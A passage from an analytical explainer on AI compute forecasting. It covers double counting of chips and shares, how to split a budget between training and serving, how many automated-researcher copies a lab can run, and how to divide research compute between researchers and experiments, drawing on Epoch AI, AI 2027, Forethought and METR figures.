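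The date of the training run also matters. If a company trained a base model in 2025 and fine-tuned it in 2026, the chip-hours used to train the base model count toward the 2026 model's total but not toward the company's 2026 budget.

### Chips with an owner and a tenant

In May 2026 SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, agreed to rent Anthropic computing capacity at two SpaceX data centres, COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II. Under the terms in SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity grows. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at COLOSSUS II when it filed.

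An estimate of a data centre's capacity from its power supply would include both the chips SpaceX uses and those it rents to Anthropic. If the two sites held 1 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic rented 400,000 of them, SpaceX would have only 600,000 for its own models while the contract lasted. Crediting SpaceX with the full million and Anthropic with another 400,000 would count 400,000 twice and give a total of 1.4 million.

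Spending can also be counted twice. At the full rate, Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for compute, and SpaceX has paid for the chips. An analyst who estimated the industry's investment by adding SpaceX's chip purchases to Anthropic's compute bill would count the same hardware twice.

Dean keeps separate lists of who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them. He projects that Microsoft will own 18 percent at the end of 2027 and that OpenAI, in the role of leading lab, will use 20 percent. OpenAI rents much of its capacity from Microsoft, so adding the two percentages would count some chips twice.

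Rental contracts also make estimates go out of date. Epoch AI's capacity estimates for Anthropic and SpaceXAI are for the end of 2025, before the agreement. Anyone who adds the rented chips to Anthropic's figure has to check whether SpaceXAI's figure already included them and, if so, subtract them from it. A forecast to 2029 also has to allow for the possibility that SpaceX takes the capacity back.

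### Growth that already includes a rising share

Dean projects that the leading lab's compute will grow 3.4 times a year. This is the product of growth in the world's stock of AI chips, at 2.25 times a year, and growth in the lab's share of that stock, at 1.5 times a year. A forecaster who starts with 3.4 and then adjusts for the leader's rising share multiplies by 1.5 a second time and gets 5.1. Over three years, this error turns a 39-fold increase into a 133-fold increase.

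The 2.25 in Dean's projection is the product of two yearly increases, about 1.65 times in chip production and about 1.35 times in chip efficiency. He measures the stock in H100-equivalents, which already give faster chips more weight. Multiplying the 2.25 by another 1.35 to allow for better chips would count the efficiency gain twice and raise the figure to about 3.

Changes in how a lab divides its compute can also be counted twice. Dean's figures imply that experiment compute will grow from an average of 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 5.25 million in the last quarter of 2027. That 525-fold increase combines a 60-fold increase in the lab's chips with an 8.75-fold increase in the share used for experiments, from 4 to 35 percent. Someone who starts from the 525-fold increase and then adds a "shift towards research" counts that shift twice.

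An estimate can multiply several shares together without double counting if it applies each share only once. In AI 2027, a fictional model called Agent-1 trains from July 2025 to February 2026. Dean starts with a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents, gives the leading lab 9 percent of it and assigns 40 percent of the lab's compute to training, which leaves about 650,000 H100-equivalents. Over eight months at 30 percent utilisation, that hardware would perform about 4e27 FLOP, which matches his projection for Agent-1.

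### Overlaps that cause no double counting

A lab can use one model to answer customers, write code for its researchers and generate training data. An estimate should count the model's training compute once and add only the inference compute for each use. Dividing the training compute among the three uses while also keeping it in the training row would count it twice.

An efficiency gain can help several uses at once. If better software halves the chip time needed for each token, a lab can generate twice as many tokens for customers, reinforcement learning and its automated researchers without changing how it divides its compute. Alternatively, it can keep output constant and use the freed chips for something else. A lab that gives serving 35 percent of its compute can either double its output for customers or free 17.5 percent of its total compute. A forecast that includes both gains counts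 that 17.5 percent twice, since together they would require 52.5 percent of the lab's compute.

The same chips can also serve customers during the day and run experiments at night. If 1,000 chips serve customers for 16 hours a day and run experiments for the other eight, they supply 16,000 chip-hours of serving and 8,000 of experiments, which add up to the 24,000 available. An estimate that lists 1,000 chips under each use counts every chip twice.

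### A checklist for auditing a forecast

- Write down the lab, the period and the unit for every figure. Don't add shares of dollars to shares of chip-hours or operations.
- List every use, including idle time, and add up the shares. One point too many or too few may be rounding, but 20 points too many means that some chips are doing two jobs.
- Find out where the compute for automated researchers comes from, and reduce another use by the same amount. If a source assumes additional chips, include them in the total and ask whether the lab could get them.
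- Check whether "training" includes generated data and the attempts made during reinforcement learning. If it does, don't add them again.
- Count each base model once, in the period when the company trained it.
- Credit rented chips to the tenant when estimating what a lab can do. Keep a separate list of owners.
- Break each growth rate into its parts before multiplying it by anything else.
- Treat an efficiency gain as more output or as freed chips. If the forecast splits it between the two, check that the parts add up to the whole gain.

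## How should a budget be split between training a model and serving it?

A lab trains a model once but needs compute to serve it every time someone uses it. The lab can use less compute for either training or serving by using more for the other, so the split that minimizes total compute depends on how much serving compute a given amount of extra training saves and on how much people will use the model.

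### How training and serving substitute for each other

A model's size is its number of weights, or parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and inference takes about 2. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 6ND FLOP to train on D tokens, and 2N FLOP for each token it later processes. The Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, connects both quantities to the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error:

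loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and researchers fit the other constants to a set of training runs. For a fixed training budget, the law gives the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per parameter. A lab that expects heavy use can instead overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma 7B, which Google trained on 6 trillion tokens, or about 860 per parameter, to illustrate how common overtraining is.

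Villalobos and Atkinson calculated from the Chinchilla law that overtraining a model with 16 times as much training compute could cut inference compute by a factor of five at the same performance. Beyond that, adding training compute becomes a very inefficient way to reduce inference compute.

A lab can also use less compute for training and more for each answer, for instance by generating many answers and keeping the best. For AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, about 30 times as much inference compute made up for using a tenth as much training compute. This trade can go much further when checking answers by computer takes little compute, as with formal proofs. In those cases, Villalobos and Atkinson think a million times as much inference compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute, but they expect few economically important tasks to be so easy to check.

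### The parity argument

Soon after Sam Altman remarked on OpenAI's daily output in February 2024, Epoch AI made an early case for using similar amounts of compute for training and inference. It took his remark to mean that OpenAI generated about 36 trillion tokens a year. Models of the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training took three times as much compute per token as inference. The two therefore used similar amounts of compute, and Epoch AI argued that this was no coincidence.

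Suppose a lab can increase training compute by *b* orders of magnitude (factors of ten), cut inference compute by *a* orders of magnitude, and keep the same performance. It starts with *T* units of training and *I* units of inference. If it moves a distance *t* along this trade-off, its total becomes

total = T × 10^(bt) + I × 10^(−at)

If the starting point is already the cheapest, a tiny move in either direction doesn't change the total. The derivative at *t* = 0 must therefore be zero:

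ln(10) × (bT − aI) = 0, so bT = aI

training's share = T / (T + I) = a / (a + b)

If training and inference compute trade off one for one, the best split gives each half the budget. For example, a lab that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could use ten times as much for training and a tenth as much for inference. It would then spend 10 units on each, for a total of 20 instead of 101, and users would notice no difference.

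Now suppose that one order of magnitude of training replaces two of inference, so *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The best split of a 300-unit budget is 200 for training and 100 for inference. A lab that started with 150 on each could raise training to 189, cut inference to 95 and get the same performance for about 283 units. The same proportional changes to the 200/100 split would raise the total to 315.

In this example, the best split is two to one, but an equal split uses only 6 percent more compute. Small errors in the exchange rate therefore matter little. The best allocations to training and serving would differ by a factor of ten only if the exchange rate were ten to one.

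With the exchange rates that Villalobos and Atkinson reported for each technique, the formula puts training's share of the total between 37 and 67 percent.

| Technique | Orders of magnitude of training | Orders of magnitude of inference | Implied training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Pruning (removing unneeded weights) | 0.7 | 1 | 59% |
| Game-tree search, weak play | 1 | 1.6 | 62% |
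| Game-tree search, strong play | 1.6 | 1.1 | 41% |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 67% |

These rates are averages over a wide range, but the formula needs the rate at the lab's current position. Villalobos and Atkinson also had no usable figures for chain of thought, the step-by-step working that later became central to reasoning models.

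### Where the parity argument can fail

Epoch AI thought the most likely problem was that labs would run out of trade-offs to make. A lab that has already made its model as small as it can may still use most of its compute for inference and have no way to reduce that further. Extra inference also has limits. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares benchmark scores with the number of tokens models used, and shows that the gains from using more tokens shrink and then level off.

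The lab also has to predict demand before it trains. Suppose the trade-off is one for one, and a lab spends 100 units on training because it expects to spend 100 on serving. If customers use the model ten times as much as expected, serving takes 1,000 units and training is 9 percent of the total. If the lab had foreseen this, it could have spent 316 units on each and delivered the same performance for 632 units instead of 1,100. A lopsided split can therefore result from a bad forecast of demand.

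The formula applies to a model's lifetime, so growth complicates the comparison with annual accounts. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A lab growing at that rate might spend 100 units training a model this year, then 100 serving it and 400 training its successor next year. Each model's lifetime spending would be split equally between training and serving, but training would take 80 percent of next year's total.

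If a lab's chips make a FLOP cost more in serving than in training, the lab should minimise dollars rather than FLOP. The same derivation then gives *a*/(*a* + *b*) as training's share of spending, and training's share of FLOP will be higher.

A lab can reach the cheapest split only if it can move chips between the two uses or buy the right kinds in advance. Whether it can do so is becoming harder to judge from processing speed alone. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while processing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The measure of capacity to run agents also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

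The formula covers only training and serving a model. It leaves out the experiments that take up most research spending, so OpenAI's roughly even split between research and inference in 2025 doesn't confirm the formula.

### Scaling laws that include inference

A developer can build expected use into the choice of model size. Sardana, Doubov and Frankle did this in 2023 by adding serving to the Chinchilla calculation. If a model will process *S* tokens for users, its lifetime compute is roughly

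6ND + 2NS

and the developer looks for the size and training length that reach a target loss most cheaply. Serving overtakes training once users have processed three times as many tokens as the model trained on. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, that is 4.2 trillion tokens, or six weeks of use at 100 billion a day.

As Roberts and colleagues point out, this calculation assumes one pass for each request. They wanted to know how to train a model that will attempt each problem many times. They therefore added the number of attempts, *k*, to the scaling law:

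loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Each attempt takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters, so a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. Success was measured with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A different version was also fitted to predict pass@k directly.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained 21 heavily overtrained models and compared them with 85 existing ones. One comparison gave every model the same training budget and the same inference budget per token. The best overtrained model had 37 million parameters and could make about 27 attempts, while a conventionally trained model with 455 million parameters could make about two. On a test of predicting a passage's last word, the small model succeeded 49.9 percent of the time and the larger one 27.3 percent. Overtrained models also scored higher on the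 other seven tasks, though on some of them both scores were close to zero. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, but the recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat.

This is good evidence that planned use should affect training, but only for small models. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and Roberts and colleagues extended their forecasts to training runs about 400,000 times larger than any they tested. By using pass@k, they also assume that someone can recognise the correct attempt, and their budget doesn't include checking the attempts. Their law doesn't determine how a lab should divide its total compute, because they fixed the training and inference budgets separately.

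### When training changes the value of another attempt

The parity formula uses a single exchange rate, but training may change how much a model gains from extra attempts. Levi (2026) studied this in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, using a setup simple enough to solve mathematically. A linear predictor learns from *n* examples, and some problems are inherently harder because their answers vary more. A perfect checker then accepts any attempt close enough to the target.

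When the number of attempts is large, the failure rate falls approximately as

failure rate ∝ k^(−β_eff), where β_eff = min(β, γ(n))

Here β depends on how many very hard problems the task contains, and γ(n) rises as training reduces the predictor's error. In an undertrained model, these errors make even moderate problems behave like hard ones. More training removes the errors, so each additional attempt helps more. β_eff stops rising once only the inherently hard problems remain.

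Making 100 times as many attempts cuts the failure rate to a tenth if this exponent is 0.5, and to a hundredth if it is 1.

Levi then divided a fixed budget between training examples and attempts. While the exponent is still rising, training is worth more than a formula with a fixed exponent suggests, because it also makes every later attempt more useful. Once the exponent levels off, he recommends putting further compute into attempts. The exact split depends on how heavily the developer weighs training error against failed attempts, so the result shows which way to shift the budget but doesn't give a general percentage.

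Levi found the predicted pattern in two small tests. In one, he trained a linear classifier on images whose labels people disagreed about. In the other, he trained a small language model on up to 6,309 maths solutions written by a larger model. In both, extra attempts became more effective with training until their effectiveness levelled off. A frontier model might not behave the same way, since his theory covers a single linear layer and he expects the plateau to depend on the model's architecture.

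The loss formula used by Roberts and colleagues omits this effect, because its exponent for attempts stays the same however well the model is trained. In their pass@k formula, training can change the spread of success rates across problems, and the optimal amount of overtraining is even higher.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Reasoning models have given developers much more control over how much compute each answer uses. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, notes that a developer can use 1,000 times as much compute on a hard maths problem as on a simple question, whereas a larger pre-trained model uses more compute on every question. He takes from Villalobos and Atkinson the estimate that ten times as much inference compute improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training compute. In the parity formula, that would give training between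 50 and 68 percent of the budget. Because the estimate is Villalobos and Atkinson's, it adds no new evidence from reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning fits the formula less well. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Ord argues that it works mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. If so, a lab that spends more on this kind of training must also spend more on inference to get the benefit. The parity argument assumes the opposite, that more training allows less inference.

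Ord also estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. If the two were simple substitutes, reinforcement learning would get a third of their combined compute. Epoch AI agrees with much of his argument but says that the data on reinforcement learning is thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. A new ability that is expensive to serve may therefore not stay expensive.

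Labs can also use long reasoning to produce training data, then train a model on that data to give similar answers with less compute. Ord cites reports that OpenAI trained o3 partly on output from the earlier o1. This moves some compute from each use of the model to a one-time training run, so it restores some of the ability to substitute training compute for serving compute, which the parity argument needs. Ord also cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4.

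Reiner Pope, a chip designer, extended the parity idea to three uses in an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. According to the notes in *How GPT-5, Claude, and Gemini are actually trained and served* (2026), he suggested as a rule of thumb that costs are lowest when a lab spends equally on pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference. Serving would then get one third of the budget, compared with half under the original rule. This smaller share follows from assuming that all three uses contribute equally to performance, which nobody has shown for a frontier model.

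In Pope's example, a model processes 50 million tokens a second for two months. According to the notes, the total is about 200 trillion tokens, close to the reported 150 trillion for pre-training, and frontier models therefore train on about 100 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. At three times the FLOP per token, however, pre-training would take more than twice as much compute as serving.

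### How GATE divides compute across an economy

A lab chooses its split to suit its own business, but *GATE* (2025), an economic model by Epoch AI, treats the split as a single choice for the whole world. In the model, an imaginary planner divides compute between training and inference to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. The model measures compute in effective FLOP, so each actual operation counts for more as algorithms improve.

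Training adds to the size of the largest training run, which determines how many kinds of work AI can do. Inference runs "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can already do. The planner can also use extra inference to reach tasks slightly beyond the trained model:

capability = largest training run × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

The exponent *m* is the number of orders of magnitude of extra inference compute that can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. Epoch AI uses a range of 1 to 2, again from Villalobos and Atkinson. With *m* = 2, using 100 times as much inference compute makes a model trained with 1e30 FLOP as capable as one trained with 1e31 FLOP. If a task requires the larger model's capability, each digital worker running on the smaller model uses 100 times the minimum inference compute. If the planner trains the larger model instead, each worker needs only the minimum.

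The best split therefore depends on how many workers the planner wants on difficult tasks. For a few workers, extra inference takes less compute than a larger training run. With millions of workers, the larger run can easily save more compute on inference than it adds in training. The split also depends on the value of automating another task. Tasks in GATE complement each other, so adding workers to automated tasks raises output little while people remain a bottleneck on other tasks. Training can relieve that bottleneck by making more tasks automatable.

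Training compute accumulates, while inference produces output only when it runs, so a planner who cares more about the future has more reason to train now. In GATE's equations, further training is no longer useful once the largest run is big enough to automate every task at minimum cost, and all compute should then go to inference.

Epoch AI advises against treating GATE's results as precise predictions. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20 percent of world output to AI development, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. GATE's treatment of research also limits what a lab can learn from it about its own budget. The planner pays for software research with money and divides compute only between training and inference, so experiments never take chips from either.

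## How many automated researchers can a lab run on the share it can spare?

Once a lab has set aside a share of its compute for automated researchers, it can work out how many copies to run at once:

copies = total capacity × share ÷ capacity that one copy needs at the chosen speed

Suppose a lab has 1 million H100-equivalents and sets aside 5 percent of them for automated researchers. If each researcher needs two H100-equivalents, the lab can run 25,000. More efficient software would let it run more on the same chips. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* relies on this effect. It holds compute constant while AI labour grows in proportion to the level of the software.

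The capacity one copy needs is the hardest part to estimate. It depends on the model's size, how fast the copy works and how much text it keeps in memory.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

To write a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory. Dean considers a model with 10 trillion parameters running on his projected 2027 inference chip. At four bits per parameter, the weights are 5 terabytes (TB). The chip can read 720 TB a second, so reading the weights takes about 7 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.2 milliseconds at the chip's 16-bit peak. A chip running a single copy would therefore do no arithmetic most of the time. This is why memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, often limits inference.

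Running copies in a batch is more efficient because the chip can read the weights once and use them to write the next token for every copy. But each copy needs its own cache, which stores intermediate results for the text that copy has processed so far. The chip has to read all the caches each time it writes the copies' next tokens, so adding copies slows all of them down.

Dean compares two ways of using 1,000 of these chips.

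| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips running each batch | 1 | 10 |
| Copies in each batch | 440 | 10 |
| Total copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Data read to write one token per copy | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Speed of each copy | 45 tokens per second | 1,350 tokens per second |
| Combined output per second | 19.8 million tokens | 1.35 million tokens |

In the slow arrangement, each chip has 17.8 TB of memory. The weights take 5 TB and Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for the caches of 440 copies. The chip can read 720 TB per second, enough to read the 16 TB of weights and caches 45 times a second. In the fast arrangement, ten chips share the reading and there are only ten small caches. Each copy works 30 times as fast, but the lab's combined output is a fifteenth as large.

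A copy would take 37 minutes to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning in the slow arrangement and 74 seconds in the fast one. The fast arrangement suits work in which each step depends on the last, while the lab can use the slow one for work that divides into many separate tasks. Dean expects labs to value the two about equally in 2027, then to favour speed in 2028 as extra copies become less useful.

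The number of slow copies depends heavily on how much text each copy handles. Dean assumes an average of 20,000 tokens, and his figures allow 25 gigabytes of cache per copy. At 200,000 tokens each, the same chips could hold only 44,000 copies. Dean also appears to assume that the model compresses its cache about tenfold, because a full cache for a model of the dimensions he gives would take 250 gigabytes at four bits per number.

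### AI 2027's 300,000 copies

For the first quarter of 2027, Dean allocates 6 percent of the leading lab's 7 million H100-equivalents to research automation. That amounts to about 4,000 of the inference chips, on which he estimates the lab could run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. Each percentage point therefore supports 50,000 copies. The whole fleet would support 5 million if all its chips suited inference equally well, but that would leave nothing for experiments, training or customers.

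Dean calculates the number of copies from memory bandwidth, but a calculation from processing speed gives a lower number. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, 300,000 copies working at 230 tokens per second need about 1.4e21 FLOP per second. Chips handle 4-bit numbers about four times as fast as 16-bit numbers, so 400,000 H100-equivalents have a 4-bit peak of 1.6e21 FLOP per second. The copies would need 86 percent of that peak, whereas Dean assumes 30 percent utilisation for the lab's whole budget. At 30 percent, these chips could run only about 100,000 copies at the same speed, and the whole fleet could run fewer than 2 million.

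Dean's figures for the end of 2027 are also inconsistent. His table has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second in the last quarter, while his summary has about 1 million at 500 words per second. Both use 6 percent of the lab's compute. Since a word takes at least one token, the summary implies at least 1.9 times as much text per second as the table, so forecasters should state which figure they use.

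Dean's copies also change during 2027, from "superhuman coders" until the middle of the year to "superhuman AI researchers" in the third quarter. According to AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a superhuman coder can do the coding involved in AI research as well as the best human coder. The 300,000 copies in early 2027 can therefore do the coding but still depend on others for much of the research. Both definitions also require the system to be faster than a person and cheap enough to run in large numbers. An AI system that matched the best researchers but needed a whole data centre for each copy wouldn't qualify, so the definition already implies that a lab can run many copies.

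### Forethought's count

In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate that a developer with enough compute to train a frontier model in early 2025 could then have used that compute to run hundreds of thousands of copies of the model, each producing about ten words per second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

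The number of parameters, N, cancels out of a simple version of this calculation. If training on D tokens lasts T seconds and each copy later writes v tokens per second, then at equal utilisation

copies = (6ND ÷ T) ÷ (2N × v) = 3D ÷ (T × v)

With 10 trillion training tokens, a run of 100 days and 13 tokens (about ten words) per second per copy, the result is about 270,000 copies. If utilisation is a third as high in inference as in training, the number falls to 90,000.

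The formula also shows why Eth and Davidson expect the number to rise. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a developer with 100 times as much training compute should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. Each copy then takes only ten times as much compute to run, so the hardware used for training can run ten times as many copies as before.

Eth and Davidson's count uses all of the compute from the training run, which can be a large part of a lab's capacity. For example, the H100s that OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5 were between 10 and 26 percent of its estimated capacity at the end of 2024. Eth and Davidson assume only that a large portion of the copies could do AI research, not that every copy would.

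They also warn that the first systems able to automate AI research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would take about five years to close, but they expect automation to speed up the improvements.

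### The agents Anthropic runs now

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic published the figure in September. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives over 30,000 for the whole company, but under Mint's narrower description, any agents on other platforms would be additional.

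| Estimate or report | Period | Number | Speed of each | Compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Early 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of copies | About 10 words per second | All of a training run's compute |
| Mint, on Anthropic | August 2026 | About 30,000 agents | Not reported | Not reported |
| Dean, table | Early 2027 | 300,000 copies | 230 tokens per second | 6% of the lab's total |
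| Dean, table | Late 2027 | 600,000 copies | 430 tokens per second | 6% of the lab's total |
| Dean, summary | Late 2027 | About 1 million copies | 500 words per second | 6% of the lab's total |

Anthropic's figure counts agents, while Dean's estimate for a few months later, which is ten times as large, counts copies that write continuously. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task. It can stay open while it waits for code to run or for a person to reply, and it needs little or no processing while it waits. If agents write for a third of the time, 30,000 of them need the processing capacity of 10,000 copies.

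Anthropic's monitoring figures give a hint of how busy the agents are. Mint reports that the company analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. The published figures don't show whether agents spent the time between decisions writing or waiting.

A very rough calculation suggests that the agents use a modest share of Anthropic's compute. If every agent wrote continuously at the speed of Dean's early-2027 copies, on a model as large as his, they would need about 40,000 H100-equivalents on his figures, or about 115,000 at 30 percent utilisation. That is 3 to 10 percent of the capacity Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The true share depends on the size and speed of Anthropic's models and could fall outside this range.

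### From copies to human-equivalents

A human-equivalent is the amount of AI output that replaces one person's work. Converting the number of AI copies into human-equivalents requires assumptions about the copies' speed, working hours and quality.

Dean puts human thinking at about ten words per second and his early-2027 copies at around 20 times that speed, so 300,000 copies do as much thinking as 6 million people. The copies can also work 168 hours a week rather than 40, which makes them equivalent to 25 million full-time workers. But if each copy needs 1,000 seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, the same 300,000 copies are equivalent to only 25,000.

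Anthropic's agents are harder still to convert into a number of researchers, because people direct their work. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work measured was fully autonomous. Dividing 30,000 agents by the number of Anthropic's researchers would therefore give the average number of agents each researcher runs, but not how many researchers the agents replace.

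It is more informative to compare what people and AI models cost to achieve the same result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this using a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to make training 1 percent faster. It then let six AI models work on the task independently, with up to $10,000 each to spend, and they made only small contributions. However, the models started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, the human cost is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

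### Why ten times the copies is not ten times the research

A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and materials can at least double output, because the second set can make the same goods as the first. In research, however, two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) starts from this difference and argues that forecasters have left out a limit on how many researchers a project can use at once.

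The usual growth models do allow for diminishing returns. For example, the pace of research might rise with the square root of the number of researchers, so that ten times as many copies make it 3.2 times as fast and 100 times as many make it ten times as fast. But these models have no ceiling, so a large enough workforce could achieve any pace. Trammell finds this implausible. However many engineers a robot factory hires today, he argues, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. He proposes a different rule:

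effective research input = the smaller of (research input available, research input that current tools can use at once)

He calls the tools and methods that raise the ceiling "parallelization technology". Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project, are an example. If a lab has 300,000 copies but can coordinate only 100,000, adding another 300,000 won't speed up research until the tools improve.

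Part of the limit comes from waiting for results. Suppose a project needs five rounds of work, each with two days of design and coding followed by five days of computing, for a total of 35 days. Copies that think 20 times as fast would cut the design and coding from ten days to half a day, but the project would still take 25.5 days. Ten times as many copies at the original speed could run ten such projects side by side, if the lab had the chips for all the experiments, but each would still take 35 days. Faster chips or shorter experiments would help more, because computing takes 25 of the 35 days.

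Copies also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they produce. Instances of the same model tend to have the same biases, so a large group may pursue the same few ideas. Trammell expects developers to make AI teams more diverse eventually. He also thinks automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without training. Switching from people to AI could therefore raise the ceiling sharply once, but the lab would then have to keep improving its tools to raise it further.

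The effect on progress depends on how fast those improvements come. If the tools improve at least as quickly as the effective research input grows, progress can accelerate as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, progress accelerates less quickly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied which of these cases applies to AI.

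*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* gives a reason to expect large gains anyway. It compares imaginary companies with the same total compute. Anyone who thinks a lab with far fewer researchers and much less time would make much less progress should, by the same reasoning, expect a lab with many more and faster researchers to make much more. The post also considers asymmetries that could break this comparison. Trammell's ceiling would be one, because adding researchers doesn't help a lab already at the ceiling, even though losing them slows down a lab below it.

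Evidence from Anthropic is consistent with AI increasing research labour more than the pace of progress. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The productivity figure comes from interviews and informal polls, which may exaggerate it, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

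Work that AI doesn't speed up could explain much of the gap. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research overall would go about twice as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. More agents would lengthen the review queue unless reviewing also became faster. However, METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would block further progress within a year, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

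Trammell suggests measuring the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed time. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools increase that size. The fixed time matters because, over a longer period, it would be hard to tell whether progress had slowed from having too many agents or from running out of easy improvements.

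## How should research compute be split between automated researchers and their experiments?

Each extra copy of an automated researcher takes chips that could have run experiments. A lab with too few copies chooses its experiments badly or starts them late, and a lab with too many can't test most of their ideas. The best split depends on how well extra thinking makes up for missing experiments, which economists describe with a standard formula.

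### The production function and its ceiling

Let *L* be research labour and *K* the compute used for experiments, each as a multiple of today's amount. The constant-elasticity production function then gives research acceleration as

acceleration = (w × L^r + (1 − w) × K^r)^(1/r)

If both inputs stay at today's level, the result is 1. The weight *w* describes this starting point, where 1 percent more labour speeds up research by about *w* percent and 1 percent more experiment compute speeds it up by about (1 − *w*) percent. The second figure is the compute elasticity of research, which changes once labour and compute grow at different rates.

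The parameter *r* describes how easily one input can replace the other. At *r* = 1 the inputs are interchangeable, so a lab could do without experiments. As *r* approaches zero, the formula becomes L^w × K^(1−w), and more labour always helps, though with diminishing returns. Below zero the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can add. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − r), which is 1 when *r* is zero and 0.5 when *r* is −1.

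A negative *r* puts a ceiling on acceleration. As *L* grows without limit, L^r shrinks to zero, and only the experiment term remains:

ceiling = (1 − w)^(1/r) × K

Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, sets *w* to 0.5 and keeps experiment compute at today's level. Even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would then make research at most 32 times as fast if *r* = −0.2, 4 times as fast if *r* = −0.5 and twice as fast if *r* = −1.

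### Splitting a fixed budget

Davidson's ceiling leaves out the compute needed to run the automated researchers. Suppose a lab has a fixed amount of research compute and uses a fraction *a* to run automated researchers and 1 − *a* to run experiments. If the whole amount would supply *n* times today's labour, then labour is L = an and experiment compute is K = 1 − a. For example, a lab with 1,000 human researchers and enough research compute to run the equivalent of a million has an *n* of 1,000.

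At the best split, moving one more chip in either direction changes nothing, because the gain on one side equals the loss on the other:

w × n^r × a^(r−1) = (1 − w) × (1 − a)^(r−1)

a/(1 − a) = (w × n^r/(1 − w))^(1/(1−r))

With *n* = 1,000, *w* = 0.5 and *r* = −0.2, the right-hand side is 0.316, so *a* is 24 percent. The lab gets 240 times today's labour, keeps 76 percent of its experiment compute and does research 6.2 times as fast as today. A forecaster who counted the same compute towards both labour and experiments would enter 1,000 times the labour and all of the experiment compute, and get a speed-up of 10.4 times.

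| *r* | Ceiling | Best share for researchers | Acceleration, compute conserved | Acceleration, compute counted twice |
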